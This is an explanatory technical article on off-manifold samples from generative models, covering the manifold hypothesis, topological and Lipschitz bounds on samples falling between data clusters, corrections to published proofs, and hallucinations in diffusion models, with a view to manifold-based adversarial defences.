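# Off-manifold samples from generative models in security-critical optimisation

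## What is a data manifold, and when is a generated sample off it?

A generative model is a neural network that learns from examples, such as photographs or protein structures, to produce new data of the same kind. Some of its outputs are unlike anything the source of the real data would plausibly produce, such as a handwritten character halfway between a 2 and an 8, or a protein whose atoms overlap. Researchers call such an output an off-manifold (or "out-of-manifold") sample. It is a blemish in an image generator, but it becomes a security problem when a defence or a safety test searches the model's outputs for the best one by some measure and treats the result as real. *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (Jang, Jha and Jha, 2019) is the founding paper on this problem, and studies defences that "pull back" a suspicious input to the nearest point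 a generative model can produce.

### Thin sets in large spaces

A greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Almost all points in that space look like static. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a thought experiment in which every pixel is repeatedly picked at random until a person sees a natural image, which in practice would never happen. But a natural image that is slightly deformed is still a natural image. The manifold hypothesis expresses both facts geometrically. It states that high-dimensional data lie on or near a smooth set of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. A manifold of dimension d looks like flat d-dimensional space close to any of its points, as a curve looks like a line and the surface of a globe looks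 like a plane.

The dimension is the number of ways the data can vary. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, include a set of 698 face images, each of 4,096 pixels, with about three degrees of freedom. They report estimates of 8 to 11 for the digit 1 in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Their estimators disagree widely, so the claim that the dimension is low is better supported than any particular value. They also think it unlikely that every data point lies exactly on a manifold. It is more plausible that the points lie close to one.

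The manifold may also consist of several disconnected pieces. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) point out that one can probably morph any handwritten 2 into any other without leaving the set of 2s, whereas the path from a 2 to an 8 passes through shapes that are neither. Their evidence is indirect. A single standard generator cannot represent disconnected data, so they trained a separate small generator for each class, with the same total compute, using class labels as an imperfect stand-in for the true pieces. On MNIST, this lowered the Fréchet inception distance, which measures mismatch with real images, from 19.1 to 13.5, while splitting the data at random raised it to 23.7. On photographs of house numbers, however, the random split did no worse than the split by class. On CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, splitting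 by class made the results worse, which they attribute to having too few images per class.

Jang and colleagues use an example in the plane that is simple enough to calculate. The manifold is a pair of arcs known as "two moons": the upper half of a circle of radius 1 around the origin, and the lower half of an equal circle around the point (1, 0.5). (The paper's formula has a sign error that would make the arcs cross, but its plots show them apart.) The arcs are 0.5 apart at their closest. The data space has two dimensions, while the manifold has one dimension and two separate pieces.

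### Why a thin manifold needs noise before it has a density

A probability density gives probability per unit of area, or of volume in higher dimensions. The distribution of points drawn exactly from the arcs has no such density, because the arcs have zero area. Any density function would integrate to zero over them, but their total probability must be one. One can define a density per unit of length along the arcs, but it has no value at points off them, which are the points in question.

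Jang and colleagues therefore treat each observation as the result of two steps: draw a point x from the manifold M, then add random noise. This gives every point y of the surrounding space a density:

p(y) = ∫ ν(y − x) p_M(x) dM(x), taken over the whole of M.

Here p_M is the density along the manifold and ν is the density of the noise. The formula averages, over every point where y could have started, the density of the noise needed to reach y. Adding noise is realistic because measured data are already noisy. Models that learn the score, which is the gradient of the log-density, also need this noise. According to *Generative Models* (2026), the score is ill-defined everywhere outside a thin manifold, and Gaussian noise fixes this by spreading the data over the full space.

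With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05 and the data split equally between the two arcs, the density is about 1.27 on an arc and about 0.000006 at (0, 0.75), halfway across one of the narrowest parts of the gap between the arcs. Since nobody can observe the manifold of real data directly, a superlevel set of the density, the region where it is at least a chosen threshold λ, serves as a stand-in. At λ = 0.01, this region consists of two separate bands, each extending about 0.16 to either side of its arc.

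### How four kinds of generator turn noise into samples

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator computes a sample from a vector of random numbers, which is usually much shorter than the data. The second network is trained to distinguish generated samples from real ones, and the generator is trained to produce samples that the second network mistakes for real. The space of input vectors is called the latent space, and the set of all possible outputs is the generator's range. When the input vector is shorter than the data, the range has zero volume in the data space, so the usual GAN has no density there and can't be used to calculate how probable a given image is.

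A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns an encoder, which compresses data into latent vectors, and a decoder, which turns latent vectors back into data. To sample, one draws a random latent vector, decodes it and, in the full model, adds Gaussian noise. The noise gives the VAE a positive density at every point of the data space. Computing this density means averaging over all latent vectors, which is intractable, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm. Many users skip the output noise, and their samples then form a thin set again. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues warn that, in autoencoders generally, the encoder may leave parts of the latent space unused, and the decoder can map those parts to points off the manifold.

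Normalising flows use a latent vector of the same length as the data and a network that one can run backwards. Each data point x then comes from exactly one latent vector z, and its density follows from how much the network G stretches space around z:

p_G(x) = p_Z(z) / |det J(z)|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of G.

A network that doubles lengths in both directions of the plane cuts the density to a quarter. Of the four kinds, the flow gives the most direct access to a density, which is why Jang and colleagues chose it for their experiments. With Gaussian latent vectors, a flow's range is the whole data space, so knowing that a point is in the range gives no information about the point.

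To train a diffusion model, one adds noise to real data in small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns the score at every noise level. To generate a sample, one draws pure noise and follows the learned scores back towards data. Every noised version of the data has an ordinary density, however thin the original manifold. Sampling can also be deterministic, in which case the model is a continuous-time normalising flow and one can calculate a density for the final samples. The learned scores and the finite number of steps both introduce error.

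### The definition, and what it depends on

Fix a noise level and a threshold λ above zero. Let p be the noisy true density and p_G the density of the generator. A point x is an off-manifold sample if

p(x) < λ ≤ p_G(x).

Jang and colleagues derive this condition as a corollary of their theorems, which show that such points must exist when a continuous generator draws from fewer separate clusters than the data have pieces. Both halves of the condition are needed, because the left half alone would include almost all of image space, most of which is static that no trained model ever outputs. For a GAN, or a VAE without output noise, p_G does not exist until one adds the same noise to the generated points. Without that noise, the definition holds only in its looser form, as a point that the model produces and the true distribution almost never would. Work on diffusion models applies a similar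 idea at every step of sampling. *Temporal Alignment Guidance* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "off-manifold phenomenon" for a partly denoised sample drifting into a low-density region of the true distribution for that noise level.

Whether a point counts as off the manifold depends on choices that the formula doesn't show, such as the noise level and the units. If the noise in the two-arc example doubles to 0.1, the density at (0, 0.75) rises to about 0.036, and the point is no longer off the manifold at λ = 0.01. Rescaling the axes also changes every density, so a threshold means little without its units. (Jang and colleagues also used 0.01, but on data they had standardised first.) Rare data cause a worse problem. If the lower arc supplied one data point in a thousand instead of half of them, the density on that arc would drop to about 0.0025, and a threshold of 0.01 would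 wrongly class the whole arc as off the manifold. A sound threshold has to lie below the density of the rarest real data and above that of the gaps, and for real images nobody knows either density.

### Neighbouring labels

Several other terms describe points that are odd in some way, and each rests on a different criterion.

| Label | What decides it | A case among handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
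| Off-manifold sample | Low true density, substantial density under the generator | A crisp generated shape that is part 2, part 8 |
| Adversarial example | A slight alteration makes a classifier err | A real 7 with faint pixel changes, which a classifier reads as a 1 |
| Out-of-distribution input | It comes from a different source than the training data | A photograph of a shoe |
| Ugly sample | It looks poor to a viewer | A generated 4, as shaky as many 4s in the training set |
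| Rare but real sample | The true source produces it, though seldom | A 7 in a style that one writer in a thousand uses |

A point can be both an adversarial example and an off-manifold sample. Moving the point (0, 1), at the top of the upper arc, down by 0.2 gives (0, 0.8), where the true density is about 0.0005, well under the threshold of 0.01. This new point is an adversarial example if a classifier assigns it to the lower arc, and it is also an off-manifold sample if a generator gives it a density of 0.01 or more. According to one hypothesis, adversarial examples in general lie far from the data manifold, and the defences that Jang and colleagues examine are based on it. The definition of an adversarial example does not require the point to be far from the manifold, since a classifier can err on a point well inside the band.

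Rare but real samples are the easiest to confuse with off-manifold ones. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) states that a low-density sample is not necessarily a hallucination, but still uses low density under the model as a warning sign. This can flag rare but real samples, and it can miss off-manifold samples in regions where the model assigns high density.

### Three tests that can disagree

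In practice, people judge whether a sample is off the manifold by its distance from real data, by its density under the true distribution, or by whether it breaks a rule of the domain.

Distance from the manifold is the easiest to measure, usually as the distance to the nearest real examples. The result depends on how distance is defined, and Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux note that two points can be close in the surrounding space but far apart along the manifold. Checking whether an autoencoder returns a sample unchanged is a shortcut, but Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that some points off the manifold can pass this check perfectly. The definition is based on true density, which can only be estimated outside toy examples. Domain rules, such as the rule that two atoms cannot occupy the same place, can be checked without estimating distance or density. However, few fields have a complete set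 of such rules, and there is none for natural photographs.

*Start Where the Data Are* (2026) includes two cases in which the tests disagree. Its single-step generators put too much probability in the gaps between clusters of data. This produced proteins with combinations of angles at which atoms would collide, and earthquakes scattered away from the observed seismic belts. The protein samples break a physical rule even when they lie only a few degrees from a permitted angle, so a distance test might miss them. An earthquake far from the known belts fails on distance and estimated density but violates no law of physics. It may be a model error or a rare event missing from the catalogue, and the catalogue alone is not enough to tell which.

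### Precision and recall

Researchers evaluate a whole generator, rather than a single point, by comparing its support with that of the real data. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set with probability one. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall inside the support of the real data, and recall is the share of real data that falls inside the support of the generator. A generator that reproduces only the upper of two equally common arcs has 100% precision and 50% recall. One that covers both arcs but puts 2% of its samples in the strip between them has 98% precision and 100% recall.

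A generator can do well on either number without getting the frequencies right. *When and how can inexact generative models still sample from the data* (2025) analyses models that learn the distribution imperfectly but whose samples still lie on its support, because their errors run mostly along the manifold rather than away from it.

Taken literally, the definitions fail when the data include Gaussian noise. The noise has some probability, however small, of reaching any point of the plane, so the support becomes the whole plane and every generator scores a precision of 100%. Practical measures therefore estimate a bounded support from samples. *MAGNET* (2026) presents a generator of brain-connectivity maps and one such measure, which projects generated maps into two dimensions and counts how many fall within the contours of held-out real data. The distribution from a rival model, DiffeoCFM,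 had the right overall shape but placed some probability just outside the contours. The projection can only err by being too lenient, since a point may fall inside a contour in two dimensions and still lie outside the data in the full space.

A related score is confusingly called "density". *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) describes drawing a ball around each real point, reaching to its k-th nearest real neighbour, counting how many balls contain each generated sample, and dividing the average count by k. With k = 5, a sample inside ten balls contributes 2. If half of the samples contribute 2 and the other half lie in no ball, the score is 1, the same as for a generator whose every sample lies in exactly five balls. The score can therefore look good even when half of the samples are off the manifold.

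### When an optimisation is security-critical

Optimising over a generator means searching its latent space for the vector whose output scores best on some objective. The search is security-critical if an adversary may choose its input, or if a protective decision depends on its output. Invert-and-classify, the defence that Jang and colleagues study, replaces an input with the nearest point that a generator can produce and then classifies that point. It meets both conditions because the attacker supplies the input and the system acts on the resulting label. A safety audit that searches a generator for inputs on which a product fails meets the second condition even without an attacker, because someone will approve or block the product based on the results. A designer who searches the same latent space for an attractive picture meets neither condition and can discard a bad result.

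## Why does a continuous generator fill the gaps between separate parts of the data?

GAN generators, VAE decoders and normalising flows are continuous functions, so a small change in the latent vector produces a small change in the output. A continuous function maps a connected set, meaning a set in one piece, to a connected set. The usual latent space is connected because a Gaussian gives some density to every vector. The generator's range is therefore also connected, so it cannot match a data manifold with two separate pieces.

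In the two-arc example, a straight line can join a latent vector that produces a point on the upper arc to one that produces a point on the lower arc. As the latent vector moves along this line, the output moves along an unbroken path that has to cross the gap. Latent vectors close to those at the crossing also produce points in the gap, so the generator has a probability above zero of sampling there.

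This argument does not establish how likely the generator is to land in the gap. The probability could be 40% or one in a trillion, but an off-manifold sample, as defined above, needs a generator density of at least λ. Jang and colleagues tried to prove that such points exist using only the continuity of the generator and the number of pieces. Their proof contains an error, and continuity is not enough without a limit on how steep the generator is.

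### When noisy data keep their separate pieces

Theorem 1 is about the data alone. It assumes that each class occupies its own manifold, that these manifolds are bounded and do not touch, and that the noise around a point varies continuously from point to point. The threshold then comes from three quantities:

- Choose a level λ that the noise density reaches around every point of the manifold M, and let ε be a radius within which the noise density is always at least λ.
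- Let ω be the smallest probability, over all points x of M, that a random draw from M lands within ε of x.
- Choose a threshold λ* no larger than ωλ, and let δ* be the radius beyond which the noise density is always below λ*.

If every two classes are more than 2δ* apart, the superlevel set of the noisy density at λ* contains all of M, and each of its connected pieces contains at most one class.

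The proof is sound. At any point of M, nearby draws occur with probability at least ω and each contributes a noise density of at least λ, so the total density is at least ωλ. At a point further than δ* from M, every draw contributes less than λ*, so the total density is below λ*. The superlevel set therefore lies within δ* of M, and the regions around two classes cannot touch if the classes are more than 2δ* apart.

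For the two arcs with noise of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.01, δ* is about 0.21. The arcs are 0.5 apart, which is more than 2δ* = 0.42, so the theorem applies. If the noise doubles to 0.1, the theorem no longer applies, because even at the highest threshold it permits, about 0.15, 2δ* is 0.61. A threshold of 0.1 would still separate the arcs, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

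Theorem 2 covers a continuous generator whose latent distribution is a mixture of n_Z Gaussians, and a data manifold with n_X pieces. According to the theorem, if n_Z is smaller than n_X, the superlevel sets of the data and of the generator at the value λ* from Theorem 1 have different numbers of connected pieces. According to Corollary 1, some point then lies inside the generator's superlevel set but outside that of the data, which is the definition of an off-manifold sample.

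### A counterexample to Theorem 2

Let the data manifold be two points on a line, −3 and 3, each with probability one half, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation 1. A threshold of 0.1 satisfies Theorem 1, since 2δ* is about 3.3 and the points are 6 apart. The superlevel set of the data is two intervals, from about −4.2 to −1.8 and from about 1.8 to 4.2.

Now take a single Gaussian as the latent distribution and define the generator as

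T(z) = F⁻¹(Φ(z)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian and F is that of the noisy data. If 30% of the Gaussian lies below z, then 30% of the data lies below T(z). This function is smooth and increasing, and its outputs have exactly the distribution of the data. The two superlevel sets therefore agree at every threshold, and at 0.1 each has two pieces. According to Theorem 2 this cannot happen, because one Gaussian is fewer than two pieces. The example extends to any number of dimensions if one applies T along the line that joins the two points and leaves the other coordinates unchanged.

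The proof by Jang and colleagues goes wrong in a single step, where it assumes that the generator maps the latent superlevel set at λ* onto the generator's own superlevel set at λ*. A generator that stretches space also lowers density, as the density formula for flows shows. At z = 0 the latent density is about 0.40, well above the threshold. T stretches lengths there by a factor of 90, so the density at the output, halfway between the two data points, is only about 0.0044, which is below the threshold. The generator's superlevel set therefore has a hole in the middle, even though the latent superlevel set is one interval around 0. The step would be harmless for a generator that stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, but Real NVP, the flow in their experiments, does not do so (NVP stands for "non-volume preserving").

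The proof also relies on the claim that a superlevel set of a mixture of n Gaussians never has more than n pieces. This is true for one Gaussian but false in general. A counterexample in the plane uses two long, thin Gaussians, each with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. One is centred at (1, 0) and lies along the x-axis, and the other is centred at (0, 1) and lies along the y-axis, so they cross at the origin. The density at the crossing is about 1.2 times the peak of either Gaussian alone. With a threshold at 0.8 times that peak, the superlevel set has three pieces, one around each centre and one around the crossing.

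The proof of Corollary 1 also assumes, without justification, that some connected piece of the generator's superlevel set contains two pieces of the data's. The generator's set can instead have too few pieces because the generator ignores one piece of the data. In the example above, the generator G(z) = 3 + z/2 produces only points around 3. Its superlevel set at 0.1 is a single interval from about 2.0 to 4.0, entirely inside the data's. The numbers of pieces differ, consistent with Theorem 2, but there is no off-manifold sample at this threshold.

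In an appendix, Jang and colleagues extend Theorem 2 from separate pieces to holes, which would mean that no Gaussian mixture could produce data shaped like a ring. They repeat the step about superlevel sets and also assume that the superlevel set of a Gaussian mixture never has a hole, but a dozen Gaussians placed close together around a circle produce one.

A weaker result still holds if the generator's steepness is limited. An invertible generator in n dimensions with Lipschitz constant L stretches distances by at most a factor of L, and therefore volumes by at most Lⁿ. Every latent vector with a density of at least λLⁿ then produces a point with a generator density of at least λ. For a single Gaussian, these latent vectors form a ball. If the outputs from this ball reach two separate pieces of the data's superlevel set, they must also cross the space between them, and the points there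 are off-manifold samples. The function T does not contradict this result. With L = 90 and λ = 0.1, the latent density would have to be at least 9, which is above the Gaussian's peak of 0.4, so the ball is empty.

This corrected version is of little use for images. In 784 dimensions, Lⁿ is about 10²³⁶ even for L = 2, so the condition almost never holds. Probabilities are easier to bound than densities because their bounds don't depend on the number of dimensions.

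### How much probability must fall in the gap

*Learning Disconnected Manifolds* (Tanielian, Issenhuth et al., 2020) gives a minimum share of off-manifold samples for GANs. The result assumes a standard Gaussian latent distribution, a generator with Lipschitz constant L, and data in two equally common pieces a distance D apart. The generator has to sample both pieces equally often.

Their main tool is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which describes how much probability a set gains when one adds every point within a distance r of it. Among all sets with the same probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least. If A has probability a, the enlarged set has probability at least

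Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + r).

Let A and B be the sets of latent vectors whose outputs land on the two pieces, each with probability a. Every vector in A is at least D/L away from every vector in B, because the generator can't stretch a shorter distance into D. One can therefore enlarge both sets by D/2L without making them overlap, and their combined probability is still at most 1. By the inequality, Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + D/2L) is then at most one half, which means that a is at most Φ(−D/2L). The share of samples on neither piece is 1 − 2a, so

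share off the manifold ≥ 2Φ(D/2L) − 1.

The ratio D/L is the shortest distance in latent space over which the generator can cross the gap, in standard deviations of the latent Gaussian. When D/L is 1, at least 38% of the samples miss both pieces. This minimum falls to 4% when D/L is 0.1 and to 0.4% when it is 0.01. For small ratios, the minimum is about 0.4 × D/L, so a generator has to be ten times as steep to put a tenth as many samples in the gap.

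No better general bound is possible, because a simple generator attains this one. Let the two pieces be the points −D/2 and D/2 on a line, and let the generator map each latent value z to Lz, clipped to the interval [−D/2, D/2]. A sample is off the manifold exactly when z lies between −D/(2L) and D/(2L), which happens with probability 2Φ(D/(2L)) − 1.

For the two arcs, which are 0.5 apart, a generator with L = 5 puts at least 4% of its samples off the arcs. This includes every point that is not exactly on an arc. If the whole superlevel set at 0.01 is accepted as real, the pieces become two bands about 0.2 apart, and the minimum drops to about 1.6%.

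The bound that Tanielian and colleagues published is weaker, since they replace the curve Φ by a straight line in the last step. For precision α, they obtain

α + (D / (√(2π) L)) · exp(−Φ⁻¹(α/2)² / 2) ≤ 1.

This gives 36% instead of 38% at D/L = 1 and makes almost no difference at smaller ratios. The paper also gives a simpler formula for high precision, in which the share off the manifold is at least √(2/π) · W(D²/4L²). W is the Lambert function, which gives the number w for which w·eʷ equals its input. The paper's inequality leads to the square root of W, so the printed bound is much too weak. At D/L = 0.1 it guarantees only 0.2% off the manifold instead of 4%, and at 0.01 it guarantees 0.002% instead of 0.4%.

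### More pieces make it worse, but slowly

The same derivation works for M pieces if they are all at least D apart and the generator samples them equally often. One enlarges all M latent sets by D/2L, and their total probability still cannot exceed 1. This gives

share off the manifold ≥ 1 − M · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1/M) − D/2L).

| Number of pieces | D/L = 1 | D/L = 0.1 | D/L = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
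| 10 | 63% | 8.5% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 76% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 16% | 1.7% |

These figures are probably too low for more than two pieces, because the derivation treats each latent set as a half-space, and no more than two half-spaces can fit side by side without overlapping.

Tanielian and colleagues have a theorem for this case too. It additionally assumes that the enlarged latent sets fill the whole latent space and are equally probable. With recall β and ε = D/2L, they show that precision is at most

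((1 + x²) / x²) · exp(−ε²/2 − εx), where x = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(βM)).

As M grows, this limit falls slowly towards zero, roughly as exp(−ε√(2 log(βM))). For moderate M, the formula can be uninformative. For example, with full recall, 100 pieces and D/L = 0.1, it gives a limit above 100% on precision, whereas the table implies a limit of 87%.

Experiments with GANs trained on two-dimensional data illustrate the theorem, varying the number of clusters and the distance between them. With 25 clusters 27 units apart, precision came close to zero. Geometry alone may not explain such low precision. By the formula behind the table, this arrangement of clusters forces precision down to 5% only if L is about 12 or less. A steeper generator could have done better, so its low precision would be due to training. In another run with nine clusters at least 9 units apart, precision improved during training and then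 levelled off at around 80%. The paper attributes the plateau to the generator reaching its maximum steepness.

### How steep trained generators become

The function T shows that a generator can fit two noisy clusters perfectly if it is steep enough. Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, calculate how steep that is. For an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centres a distance D apart, any generator that reproduces the mixture exactly from a standard Gaussian must satisfy

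L ≥ σ · exp(D² / 8σ²).

In the counterexample above, D is 6 and σ is 1, so L must be at least e^4.5, or about 90, which is the slope of T at zero. They also prove that in one dimension no other exact generator has a smaller Lipschitz constant than T. This minimum grows very quickly with the distance between the centres, reaching about 270,000 at 10 standard deviations and about 5 × 10²¹ at 20.

They trained a GAN and a VAE on 50,000 samples from such mixtures in one dimension, increasing the distance between the centres and averaging over ten runs. Both networks soon fell far short of the required steepness. With centres 20 standard deviations apart, the VAE placed many samples between the clusters. The GAN was much steeper and placed fewer there, but it failed to reproduce parts of the clusters. Both networks put about as little probability in the middle as the isoperimetric bound permits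 for their measured Lipschitz constants. This is the best evidence that limited steepness, rather than another training fault, causes the samples in the gap, at least in one dimension.

Engineers often limit a generator's steepness because doing so makes training more stable. When Salmona and colleagues used spectral normalisation to hold the generator's Lipschitz constant to at most 1, the GAN concentrated on one cluster instead of spreading its samples across the gap. When they allowed constants of about 5, 15 and 25, the GAN began to produce both clusters but also became more prone to mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a small part of the variety in the data.

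They also bound the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For two disconnected pieces, of which the more common has probability p, this distance is at least

Φ(D/2L + Φ⁻¹(p)) − p.

For D/L = 1, the bound is 19% when the pieces are equal, half of the 38% calculated above, and about 6% when one piece contains 90% of the data. But it covers every generator with that Lipschitz constant, including one that samples the pieces unequally or misses one of them.

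All of these results depend on how well separated the data are. The GAN and the VAE did better on actual handwritten 3s and 7s than on noisy copies of one 3 and one 7, and Salmona and colleagues suggest that the real digits are less separated. They consider it an open question whether natural images form separate clusters. Ordinary generators succeed on photographs of faces, which may be a sign that those images do not form separate clusters.

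### Where the borders run in latent space

A generator trained on several clusters divides its latent space into regions, one for each cluster, and the off-manifold samples come from the borders between them. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, assign each latent vector to the cluster whose centre is nearest to its output. A vector exactly on a border produces a point that is equally far from two centres and belongs to neither cluster. Because the generator's output can change only so fast as the latent vector changes, vectors within a certain distance of the border also miss both clusters. Precision is therefore at most 1 minus the probability of drawing a latent vector within that distance of a border.

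Their lemma makes the border too thick. It extends the border on each side by the distance between the nearest centres divided by L, when it should extend it by half the gap between the clusters divided by L. A counterexample is the generator that outputs Lz between two points and is constant beyond them. At D/L = 1, its precision is 62%, but the printed lemma would limit it to 32%. The correction changes the constants in their results but not the link between borders and precision.

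The best generator is then the one whose borders have the lowest probability. For two equally common clusters, the best border is a flat one through the centre of the Gaussian. For three, it is three half-planes that meet at equal angles, like the blades of a propeller. Emanuel Milman and Joe Neeman proved in 2022 that the best way to divide a d-dimensional Gaussian space into m equally probable regions, with m at most d + 1, is to place m points at equal distances from each other and assign every vector to the nearest one. Using this theorem, Issenhuth and colleagues show that a sufficiently steep generator with such regions comes arbitrarily close to the best possible precision, provided that it samples all clusters equally and the clusters are roughly equidistant. In their bounds, the share of samples off the manifold grows at least as fast as √(log m), and with the best arrangement it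 grows no faster than √(m log m).

Trained GANs show some of this structure. If the regions have flat borders, a linear classifier should predict the class of an image from its latent vector. Its accuracy was 90% for a GAN trained on MNIST, 65% to 71% for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and 27% to 31% for CIFAR-100. Issenhuth and colleagues varied the width of the network and found that this accuracy correlated with the precision of the GAN, at 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100. A wider network may improve both independently, so the correlation does not show that better borders raise precision.

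A GAN can miss the manifold because the data form separate clusters or because its range has the wrong dimension. To distinguish between these causes, researchers first trained a GAN with a five-dimensional latent space and the class label as an extra input, so its images lie on sets of at most five dimensions. They then trained ordinary GANs, without labels, on these artificial images. As the latent dimension of the ordinary GANs increased, precision levelled off at the same value as on the real CIFAR-10 images. The researchers concluded that the separation between clusters matters more than the dimension. The result fits that explanation, but a weakness shared by the GANs trained on real and artificial images could produce the same limit on precision.

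Their evidence that image data are disconnected is less convincing. They grouped images into clusters with the k-means algorithm and trained a linear classifier to separate the clusters, which it did with 93% to 98% accuracy. But k-means assigns each point to the nearest centre, so its clusters always have flat borders between them, and the classifier would do well even on a single connected cloud of points.

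### Three ways to avoid the gap

A generator can leave the gap empty by dropping one piece of the data, but this lowers recall. Producing that piece only rarely still leaves samples in the gap. If one piece receives 1% of the samples and D/L is 1, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 8% of all samples fall off the manifold. That is far less than the 38% for equal pieces, but it is at least eight times the share that falls on the rare piece.

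Another possibility is to use a latent distribution that has separate clusters of its own. A mixture of Gaussians is still connected, strictly speaking, but it lets the generator cross the gap where the latent distribution has little probability. Jang and colleagues used two latent Gaussians with centres 5 apart and standard deviations of 0.5. With this mixture rescaled to the same overall variance as a standard Gaussian, a generator with D/L = 1 can keep the share of samples in the gap to about 0.7%. Choosing between two entirely separate generators can remove the crossing altogether, and so can discarding samples from the steepest parts of a single generator, as Tanielian and colleagues propose. Latent mixtures and sets of separate generators require choosing the number of clusters or generators, and even the right number does not guarantee success. In one run by Jang and colleagues, a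 flow with two latent Gaussians side by side still joined the two arcs.

The remaining option is a very steep generator. To keep the share in the gap below one in a million, L must be about 400,000 times the width of the gap, far above the values of 5 to 25 at which the one-dimensional GANs were already becoming unstable. Even then, the region of latent space that maps into the gap only becomes narrower, and a search over the latent space can still reach it, however rarely random sampling does.

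## Do diffusion models and likelihood scores escape the problem?

A diffusion model produces a sample in many small steps, which together can form a very steep function even if no single step is steep. If each of 1,000 steps stretches distances by 2%, the whole chain stretches them by a factor of about 400 million. A GAN has to reach its full steepness in one pass.

The bounds for one-step generators also apply to diffusion models, with L as the Lipschitz constant of the whole sampling chain. They apply even if the sampler adds fresh noise at every step, because the output is then a continuous function of all the noise vectors together. A diffusion model therefore cannot leave the gap between two separate parts of the data empty, but it can make the share of samples there very small.

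Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, measured this share for three clusters on a line, centred at 1, 1.5 and 2 with standard deviation 0.035. They counted a sample as off the data if it lay more than six standard deviations from every centre, which leaves gaps 0.08 wide between neighbouring clusters. About 5 in 100,000 samples were off the data. By the isoperimetric inequality, a one-step generator that samples the three clusters equally would need a Lipschitz constant of about 1,100 to match that share.

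### Samples between the modes

The samples that remain in the gaps are the subject of Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*. They define a hallucination as a generated sample in the set

{x : q(x) < ε},

where q is the true density and ε is zero or vanishingly small. This is the left half of the definition of an off-manifold sample. Any generated point in the set counts, even if the generator's own density there is far below the threshold λ. They speak of mode interpolation when a hallucination lies on a straight line between two points that the data do support. (A mode is a peak of the density, here a cluster of data.)

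Their simplest experiment used three Gaussian clusters centred at 1, 2 and 3 with standard deviation 0.05. They trained a standard diffusion model on 50,000 points and drew 100 million samples, because the effect is too rare to see clearly in a small sample. Some samples fell between neighbouring clusters, where the true density is practically zero. These samples became rarer with distance from the clusters, and more training data and more sampling steps both reduced their number. In a second experiment with 25 clusters on a square grid, they appeared only between nearest neighbours and not along the diagonals.

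Moving the third cluster from 3 to 4 made samples in that gap much rarer. For a one-step generator of fixed steepness, by contrast, the minimum share of samples in the gap grows with the gap's width. A plausible reason is that a diffusion model separates distant clusters early in sampling, when noise is high, and has many steps left to move a stray point back to a cluster.

Aithal and colleagues trace the stray samples between clusters to the learned score. Suppose the data are the two points −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The best estimate of the clean value behind a noisy value x is tanh(100x), which rises from −0.96 to 0.96 as x goes from −0.02 to 0.02. The true score contains the same steep rise. In their experiments the network learned a gentler slope, and when they replaced the learned score with the true one, the stray samples disappeared. This is strong evidence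 that the learned score is the cause, but the test is only possible on artificial data, where the true score is known.

### Why sharpening the score is not a simple cure

For real data, one can calculate the exact score only for the training set with added noise, not for the distribution the data came from. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, points out that sampling with this exact score only reproduces the training examples. A model produces new samples only because the network learns an imperfect, smoother version of this score.

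He analyses the case of two training points at −1 and 1. Small networks with regularised weights learned a score that was correct close to each point but replaced the jump between them with a straight line. The training loss hardly penalises this error because, with noise of 0.1, a noisy training example lands within 0.02 of the midpoint less than once in 10²⁰ draws.

In his model, the score stays exact within κ noise standard deviations of each point, and one can solve the deterministic sampling process by hand. Every trajectory that starts in the middle band ends strictly between −1 and 1. If sampling starts from the noisy training distribution at a noise level of 0.2 and κ is 2, his formulas imply that about 2.3% of samples end between the two points. Most of these end close to one of the points, and only about 0.02% of all samples reach the middle half of the interval.

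Chen presents this as the source of a diffusion model's creativity. If −1 and 1 are two photographs from one connected piece of the manifold, the points between them may be valid new photographs, but the same mechanism produces off-manifold samples if they come from separate pieces. The two training points alone do not determine which case applies, so a method that sharpens the score everywhere risks making the model copy its training data.

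Bhosale and colleagues tested the link between smoothness and hallucination by varying smoothness directly. With their three clusters on a line, stronger weight regularisation and smaller training sets both made the learned score smoother and produced more samples outside the clusters. A training penalty that favours a sharper score cut the rate of such samples from about 5 to about 3 in 100,000. On photographs of hands, error in the learned score explained 44% of the variation in hallucinations. This error had to be estimated because the true score for hands is unknown.

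They also offer a theorem, which is less informative than they suggest. For a point at distance δ from a high-density region, they show that the model's density is at least

C · exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2),

where C is the lowest density on the edge of the region, S bounds the size of the score, and L is the score's Lipschitz constant. They conclude that a smooth score, with a small L, forces probability into the gap. But a model that reproduces a Gaussian cluster of standard deviation σ must have an L of at least 1/σ², because the score changes at that rate inside the cluster. With L at this minimum, the formula gives exactly the tail that the cluster has anyway. For a model that fits its clusters, the theorem therefore never guarantees more density in the gap than the true distribution has there. The experiments support the link between smoothness and hallucination, but the theorem does not.

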